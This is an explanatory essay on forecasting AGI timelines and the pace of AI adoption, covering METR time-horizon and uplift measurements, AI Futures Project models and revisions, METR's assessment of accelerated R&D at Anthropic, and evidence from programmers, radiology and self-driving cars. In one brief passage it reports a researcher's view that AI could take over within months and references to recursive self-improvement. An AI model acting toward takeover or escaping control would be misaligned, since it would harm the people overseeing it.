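Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is one, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Thirty-year inflation-protected American bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025, so bond investors as a group did not expect explosive growth soon.

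Investors could be wrong about when AGI will arrive. A trader who is sure it will arrive in 2028 may not profit from that belief until other traders share it. Government deficits and borrowing to build data centres also move interest rates. The method tests whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, so a laboratory could build AGI without affecting rates if investors expected its benefits to take decades.

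### Compute-based models

A compute-based forecast starts with an estimate of the compute AGI would need. The forecaster then projects how much effective compute the largest training runs will use. The forecast date is the year the projection passes the estimate. Cotra's brain-based forecast worked this way, and its revised median was about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses using more recent trends put the central estimate around 2030.

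If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each tenfold increase in the compute required for AGI delays its estimated arrival by one year. Cotra's estimates of that requirement span 17 powers of ten, so the earliest and latest dates would be 17 years apart, or further apart if growth slowed. A forecaster can narrow this range only by deciding which comparison with the brain to trust, and nobody has shown that matching the brain's compute produces AGI.

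Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research before it can replace researchers. Under many assumptions, this loop cuts the time between the first noticeable speed-up and full replacement to a few years. The result depends mostly on how fast AI can take over research tasks, and in 2023 that speed was also a guess. Forecasters have since looked for ways to measure it.

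### Extending METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours, though it may need only minutes to do so.

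To get a date, a forecaster chooses a target horizon and assumes a steady doubling time:

months to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

For example, going from an eight-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes eight doublings. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate eight doublings would take 56 months. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for recent models, and at that rate eight doublings would take 28 months.

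Choosing the target horizon is harder than measuring the trend. Nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before a company could do without human engineers, and the AI Futures Project is unsure that any finite horizon would be enough. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In April 2026 he cut the horizon he requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he assumed, that change alone moved the forecast about six months earlier.

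The measurements are also becoming less reliable as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Some forecasters therefore infer a new model's horizon from its score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such inferred horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test task with a clear goal.

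If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI would reach a given horizon on real work only about a year and a half later than on tests, because 33 is about five doublings and each takes 3.5 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure for real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern lasts, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

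### The three-parameter model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted coding uplift as its preferred measure. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The project's milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI for coding.

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus one, which is the part that AI adds. It assumes that this number doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

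log2(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with the starting uplift and the doubling time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings to reach 20x | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
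| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

All four starting points have some support. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April. The endpoint matters much less. Using 32x, the figure from the project's full model, adds less than four months to the central forecast.

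The doubling time has the weakest evidence. Staff surveys at Anthropic showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one went from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. But the surveys aren't comparable. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. Some of the growth may come from this change of method.

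### Why three agreeing forecasts can be wrong together

The project also made forecasts from the time horizon and from revenue. For revenue, it fitted the leading AI company's annualised sales to Epoch AI's index and found that sales have grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

If the answer is 20 times present revenue, a company growing sixfold a year, the middle of the range the project assumed, would get there in 20 months. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, it would take about 23 months. The estimate also depends on which company is used, since Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing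 a company sets aside for customers, neither of which directly measures how well its models write code.

Estimates based on coding uplift, time horizon and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that their existing views might have biased their choices. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

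In the full model, each measure determines only how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The date also depends on how fast effective compute grows, and all three forecasts use the same projection for that. If the projection underestimates that growth, all three dates will be too late.

### Revisions since *AI 2027*

The project became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication in April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year for an event can come well before the median, which is the year in which the chance that it has happened reaches 50%.

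The model behind the scenario gave weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that such a curve becomes infinite on a date that hardly depends on the data. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an endless series of doublings takes ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second.

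The AI Futures Project has partly accepted this. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later. The main reason the project gave was a different one, that AI would speed up research less before full automation than the old model had assumed. In August 2026, however, the project acknowledged that an accelerating time horizon can lead to "vastly different predictions" depending on its shape, and gave the time-horizon method less weight than uplift, where the shape matters less. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which gave December 2028 for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder. His own median was 2030, and in August he still thought that looked more accurate.

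The later date was soon brought forward. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time after seeing the new models' results. The August revision moved the dates only slightly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

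From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR internal data on released and unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. The study's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which covers tasks with checkable answers.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that estimate. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

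The unreleased models are important to this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks the results for internal models rule out that explanation.

Even so, the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's scores used to grow comparatively slowly, so some of its gain may be catching up. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the benchmarks.

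The claim that AI caused the acceleration is harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. Even with the redacted material, METR had no decisive evidence on this point, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. The 80% is therefore an informed opinion from people who saw more than anyone else outside the company, but other outsiders can't reproduce it.

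Anthropic has a safety threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

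### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by a factor of much more than two. (She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Because the true split and the size of the speed-up are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

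Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If researchers' time and experimental compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of their time. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work from the same people. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to perhaps 10x. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12x, but METR gave these little weight because the staff had answered without much thought.

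The squaring makes this result very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast. The same steps then require algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers to do about 2.6 times as much work. That is close to what Kokotajlo assumed in August for coding.

A 10x speed-up would bring the Automated Coder very close, because going from 10x to 20x in the three-parameter model takes about 1.1 doublings, or less than six months. A speed-up in coding is not the same as a speed-up in research as a whole, but the AI Futures Project presumes that the coding speed-up is larger. However, METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. One might expect a company whose AI was six months from making its engineers unnecessary to have examples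 of this already.

### The November revision

METR's findings surprised the forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, who had supplied one of the uplift estimates behind the August model, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.7 due to AI. Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive version, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

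All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task will exist before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

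The estimated arrival date of the AI researcher depended on the method. A straight-line projection of research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending a chart of how much research Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid 2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the August model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up.

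That last method needs care because, when an outcome happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, only the futures with the most extreme parameters pass the filter. They may fit November's speed-up because their parameters are right, or because only extreme values can make up for some other error in the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the filtered model gave later dates. Several of the methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement has much the same weakness as the agreement in August.

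In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) initially accepted the METR result but came to think people had reacted too strongly. He suspects more compute for experiments caused some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training runs, which is a different quantity. If he is right, the acceleration could slow when Anthropic's spending on experiments slows.

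He also objects to the assumption that progress in AI research will carry over to every other field. An AI might replace Anthropic's researchers and still lack the data to become an expert in medicine or law, where nobody can check an answer in seconds. METR studied only progress within AI research. This is a good reason to treat the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 as much better supported than the forecast of AI that outperforms experts in every field.

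Davidson makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but has changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling of progress is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop AI labour from helping much. The shortage could still limit progress later, when labs have plenty of AI systems doing research but must wait for chips to test their ideas.

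### Dates from named people

Company leaders mostly give dates without a published method. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November report on Digg. Legg uses that term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, a much lower bar than outperforming experts.

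Outsiders have also changed their estimates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel, who had pressed Amodei on why firms weren't already handing work to AI, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

| Source | Date of statement | What it refers to | Forecast or target |
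|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Target set in 2025 | Autonomous AI researcher | By early 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
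| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 90% within ten years |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 (median) |

The forecasts differ more than their dates suggest. Legg gives a 65% probability to a modest milestone, while Lifland and colleagues give up to 65% to a far more demanding one by the same date. Amodei's figure is for when he would be nearly certain, which is the only reason it looks cautious. He has also said such AI could come within one or two years. OpenAI's entry is a target rather than a forecast.

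Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown, and Amodei has argued for one too. If governments or companies agreed to one, the AI researcher might not appear in 2027 even if the forecast was right about the technology.

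## How long it takes for AI to come into wide use

Even if a laboratory builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, hospitals and tax offices may take years to use anything like it. The system has to be reliable enough to depend on. Engineers have to connect it to a firm's files and older software, and managers have to reorganise work around it. Insurers, courts and regulators also have to accept it where mistakes can injure or ruin people.

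Making AI reliable takes longer than a good demonstration suggests, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it succeeds 98% of the time. METR usually measures time horizons at a 50% success rate, and few employers would give an AI work that it fails at half the time unless somebody checked it. Patel told Amodei that models do perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from his interviews. He still hires people for this, because an employee improves with feedback and he has found no comparable way to teach a model.

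Amodei described integration as "fiddly". A firm may have to change its security permissions, or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. The model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to realise it is needed and ask for it.

### The argument for decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to come into wide use. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They start from the premise that AI does good or harm when people deploy it. Laboratories invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people learn to use the products, each at a different speed. A sudden advance in methods therefore need not have sudden effects.

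In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that caution slows the adoption of AI in work where errors are costly. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases doctors had already found.

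Narayanan and Kapoor think that people change their habits slowly even when little is at stake. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving people access to a tool doesn't mean that they use it.

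AI products also have to learn from real-world use, which limits how fast they improve. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car that is still learning can kill someone. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, and privacy rules limit what firms can share, so each firm has to learn many of the same lessons separately.

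Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks because the legal work that would change the profession most is the hardest to test. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which mostly tests recall. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and no answer key exists for it.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that AI will transform different parts of the economy at different times. As automation makes some tasks cheap, people will move to tasks that machines can't yet do. This argument doesn't require AI progress to stall, so they were puzzled when readers disappointed by GPT-5 came to agree with them. A brilliant new model isn't evidence against the argument either, because it has to be judged on how much people use AI and what changes when they do.

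### What happened with electricity

Electrification is their main precedent. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) shows that the delay ended abruptly. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturers' output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital they used. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year. It rose 76% in that decade, compared with at most 35% over the previous three.

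In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the same shafts. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the others. Making these changes usually required a new building, and scrapping a working steam plant rarely paid. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, as utilities built large regional power stations. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

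David and Wright give motors only part of the credit. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, and they could do so in the new factories.

The comparison with AI holds only in part. Much of the delay came from expensive buildings and machines that still worked, whereas an insurer can give its clerks a language model without replacing its offices. The insurer still has to reorganise the clerks' work, and nobody knows how long that takes when the buildings can stay. A slow start also doesn't prove that later gains will be slow, since productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s.

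### The argument that AI will spread faster

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool needed meetings, a contract, technicians and training, whereas a doctor who wants to check a treatment plan can open a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a figure that a doctor on the team finds believable. It argues that general-purpose AI fits into existing work much as a paralegal fits into a law firm, so it can spread without an institution's approval and sometimes against its rules.

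Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The 12% and 76% figures are so far apart that the two surveys must have reached different doctors or counted different things. Even the higher figure would not show that AI had changed how hospitals work, because a doctor can consult a chatbot every day while the hospital keeps the same staff, appointments and paperwork.

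The AI Futures Project also argues that AI could have enormous effects before most firms use it. In its scenario, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own models well, so they can use a new one almost immediately. If they used it to build far more capable AI, that AI could help remove obstacles elsewhere, including by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The forecasters accept that factories would take longer, because the robots would have to be built first.

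AI can already help to install itself in a small way. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases, though it still needs the firm's permission to read them. Writing that software used to be a large part of the cost of any new system.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI can't remove limits that lie outside the AI, such as laws and institutions. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made a similar exception for a future "discontinuity". In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do. AI is now apparently speeding up research at Anthropic, so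 the exception deserves more than a footnote. Recursive self-improvement would weaken their case most in software and research, and least where a regulator has to approve each use.

Amodei takes a middle position and expects the spread of AI to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He told Patel that models' abilities rise along one steep curve and their use in the economy along another, later one. He said some large companies take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Anthropic's coding tool, but an executive still has to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei guessed that even a "country of geniuses" would multiply revenue by only three to five each year, or perhaps ten, once sales had reached hundreds of billions of dollars. His example of the slowest possible case was polio, which health workers are still trying to eradicate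 half a century after they got a vaccine.

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which fits his description so far. But revenue measures what customers buy, and a firm can buy a lot of AI before changing how it works.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

Programmers were among the first to adopt AI, and researchers have measured its effect on them more carefully than on most other workers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers. They worked on large, established open-source projects and had contributed to them for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For nearly every task, the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer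 could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including how well the developers already knew their projects. They don't claim that AI slows programmers down in general. A newcomer to a project has more to gain from a tool that can read all the code in minutes. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and the models are now far out of date. The finding that has held up best is that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

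In August 2025, METR started a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, so the results are consistent with AI having no effect in either group.

METR thinks these numbers are too low. More developers refused to take part this time because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A participant in the original trial had done something similar, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the first result may also be somewhat too pessimistic.

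Leaving one task out of a trial can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer submits nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The measured speed-up would be 1.04 times. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, a speed-up of almost two times.

Surveys give much higher figures. The fourfold average from Anthropic's staff in April came from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack, according to METR (2026). METR's own survey of 349 technical workers that spring found a median speed-up of three times. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

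| Evidence | Who took part | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | 0.84 times (they believed 1.25) |
| METR follow-up, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | 1.2 times |
| METR follow-up, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 1.04 times |
| METR survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 times (value: 1.4 to 2) |
| Anthropic staff poll, April 2026 | 130 people | 4 times |

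AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value, because it changes which tasks they choose. A researcher who works 40 hours a week might spend one of them using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The same week's work would have taken 59 hours without AI, so she reports a speed-up of about 1.5 times. But she would never have spent 20 hours on a dashboard. If it is worth no more to her than an ordinary hour's work, the value of her week hasn't changed.

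People may also overestimate their gains. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

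The trials therefore probably understate AI's benefit, because they miss the tasks on which it helps most, while the surveys probably overstate it, because they count work that people would otherwise have skipped. The trials and surveys also cover different periods, and models improved a lot between August 2025 and April 2026. I estimate that in early 2026 AI multiplied the value of a typical programmer's work by between 1.2 and 2, but I have little confidence in either end of that range.

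Amodei's own estimate for that period was lower than his staff's. He told Patel in early 2026 that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier. His estimate and his staff's can both be right, because if a company does a fifth of its work four times as fast and the rest at the same speed as before, it speeds up by about 18% overall.

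Patel asked why the world wasn't full of new software if programmers were so much more productive, and why the company with the best coding model never pulled far ahead of its rivals. Amodei answered that a 5% gain was too small to notice, and that the advantage had only just begun to matter.

### A quarter of firms and one employee in six

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

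The Census and Gallup figures are compatible because most businesses are small, so a count of businesses gives little weight to the large employers where many people work. Employees can also use a chatbot their employer never bought. The gap between 53% and 16% is more informative. If every daily user saved one hour in an eight-hour day, and nobody else saved any, the country would save 2% of its working hours. A gain of that size, spread over several years, would be hard to find in national productivity figures.

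McKinsey's result gives Narayanan and Kapoor their best support, because companies have had several years to profit from using AI. But the result could also have other explanations: competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers, and a company may be paying for both AI and the old way of working.

Some projects have moved much faster. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The job covered about 535,000 lines of code and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, so the project also promoted its own product. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer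 did most of the work, with a team's support and an AI bill of about $120,000. He estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

Software rewrites suit AI unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one has to do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. Few people have to agree to the change, and customers may never notice it. A bank that wanted AI to approve loans would have no old program to compare against and would have to explain its refusals to regulators. The rewrites show how quickly AI can come into use when a job has almost none of the usual obstacles.

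### Radiology and self-driving cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Software soon matched radiologists at finding some conditions, such as pneumonia on chest X-rays. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Yet radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than ten years earlier. Hinton's longer deadline passed in November 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans.

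Mousa found obstacles at nearly every step of bringing AI into radiology. Most tools look for one condition in one type of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a day's work, and they often do worse on scans from other hospitals. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software make a diagnosis alone. One study found that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did that part instantly, a radiologist could do about 1.6 times as much work. Hospitals that can read scans faster also tend to order more of them.

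Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, about eight times as many as in May 2024. But if the average ride is five miles, Waymo's cars cover only about 100 million miles a year, or about one in every 30,000 miles that Americans drive.

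Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of how safety concerns slow the adoption of AI. The AI Futures Project blames the delay on how inefficiently the software learned, noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Much of the delay did come from a lack of ability, since the cars could handle ordinary streets years before they could handle rare events such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

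But even if the software had learned to drive faster, companies would still have had to prove that their cars were safe. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are no worse. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, that would take two and a half years. A company can shorten the wait by counting injuries, which are more common, or by running more cars, though a city may not want more cars until the company has shown that they are safe.

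The two histories differ in how much of a job the machine replaces. A driverless taxi does the driver's whole job, so once it is safe enough, the company can expand as fast as it can build cars and get permits. Radiology software does only part of a job, so the hospital still needs someone for the rest. Office work is like radiology for now, but it would become more like taxi driving if an AI agent could do a clerk's entire job.

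### Entry-level office jobs

Amodei warned in May 2025, and again in January 2026, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The five years in the later warning end in January 2031, so it is too early to call that warning wrong.

He doesn't expect jobs to disappear as soon as AI can do the work. He told Patel that in software, AI first writes 90% of the code and then all of it. Next it does 90% of engineers' whole tasks, including testing and setting up machines, and then all of today's tasks. Even then, engineers could move on to managing the AI. He does expect demand for engineers to fall by 90%, but later still.

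White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs and name AI as a possible cause.

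Even if AI caused the whole gap of 1.5 million jobs, that would be well short of Amodei's forecast. If a tenth of America's roughly 100 million knowledge workers hold entry-level jobs, the half in his forecast would be five million jobs. The gap is 30% of that number, and the share would be lower if some of the missing jobs were senior ones.

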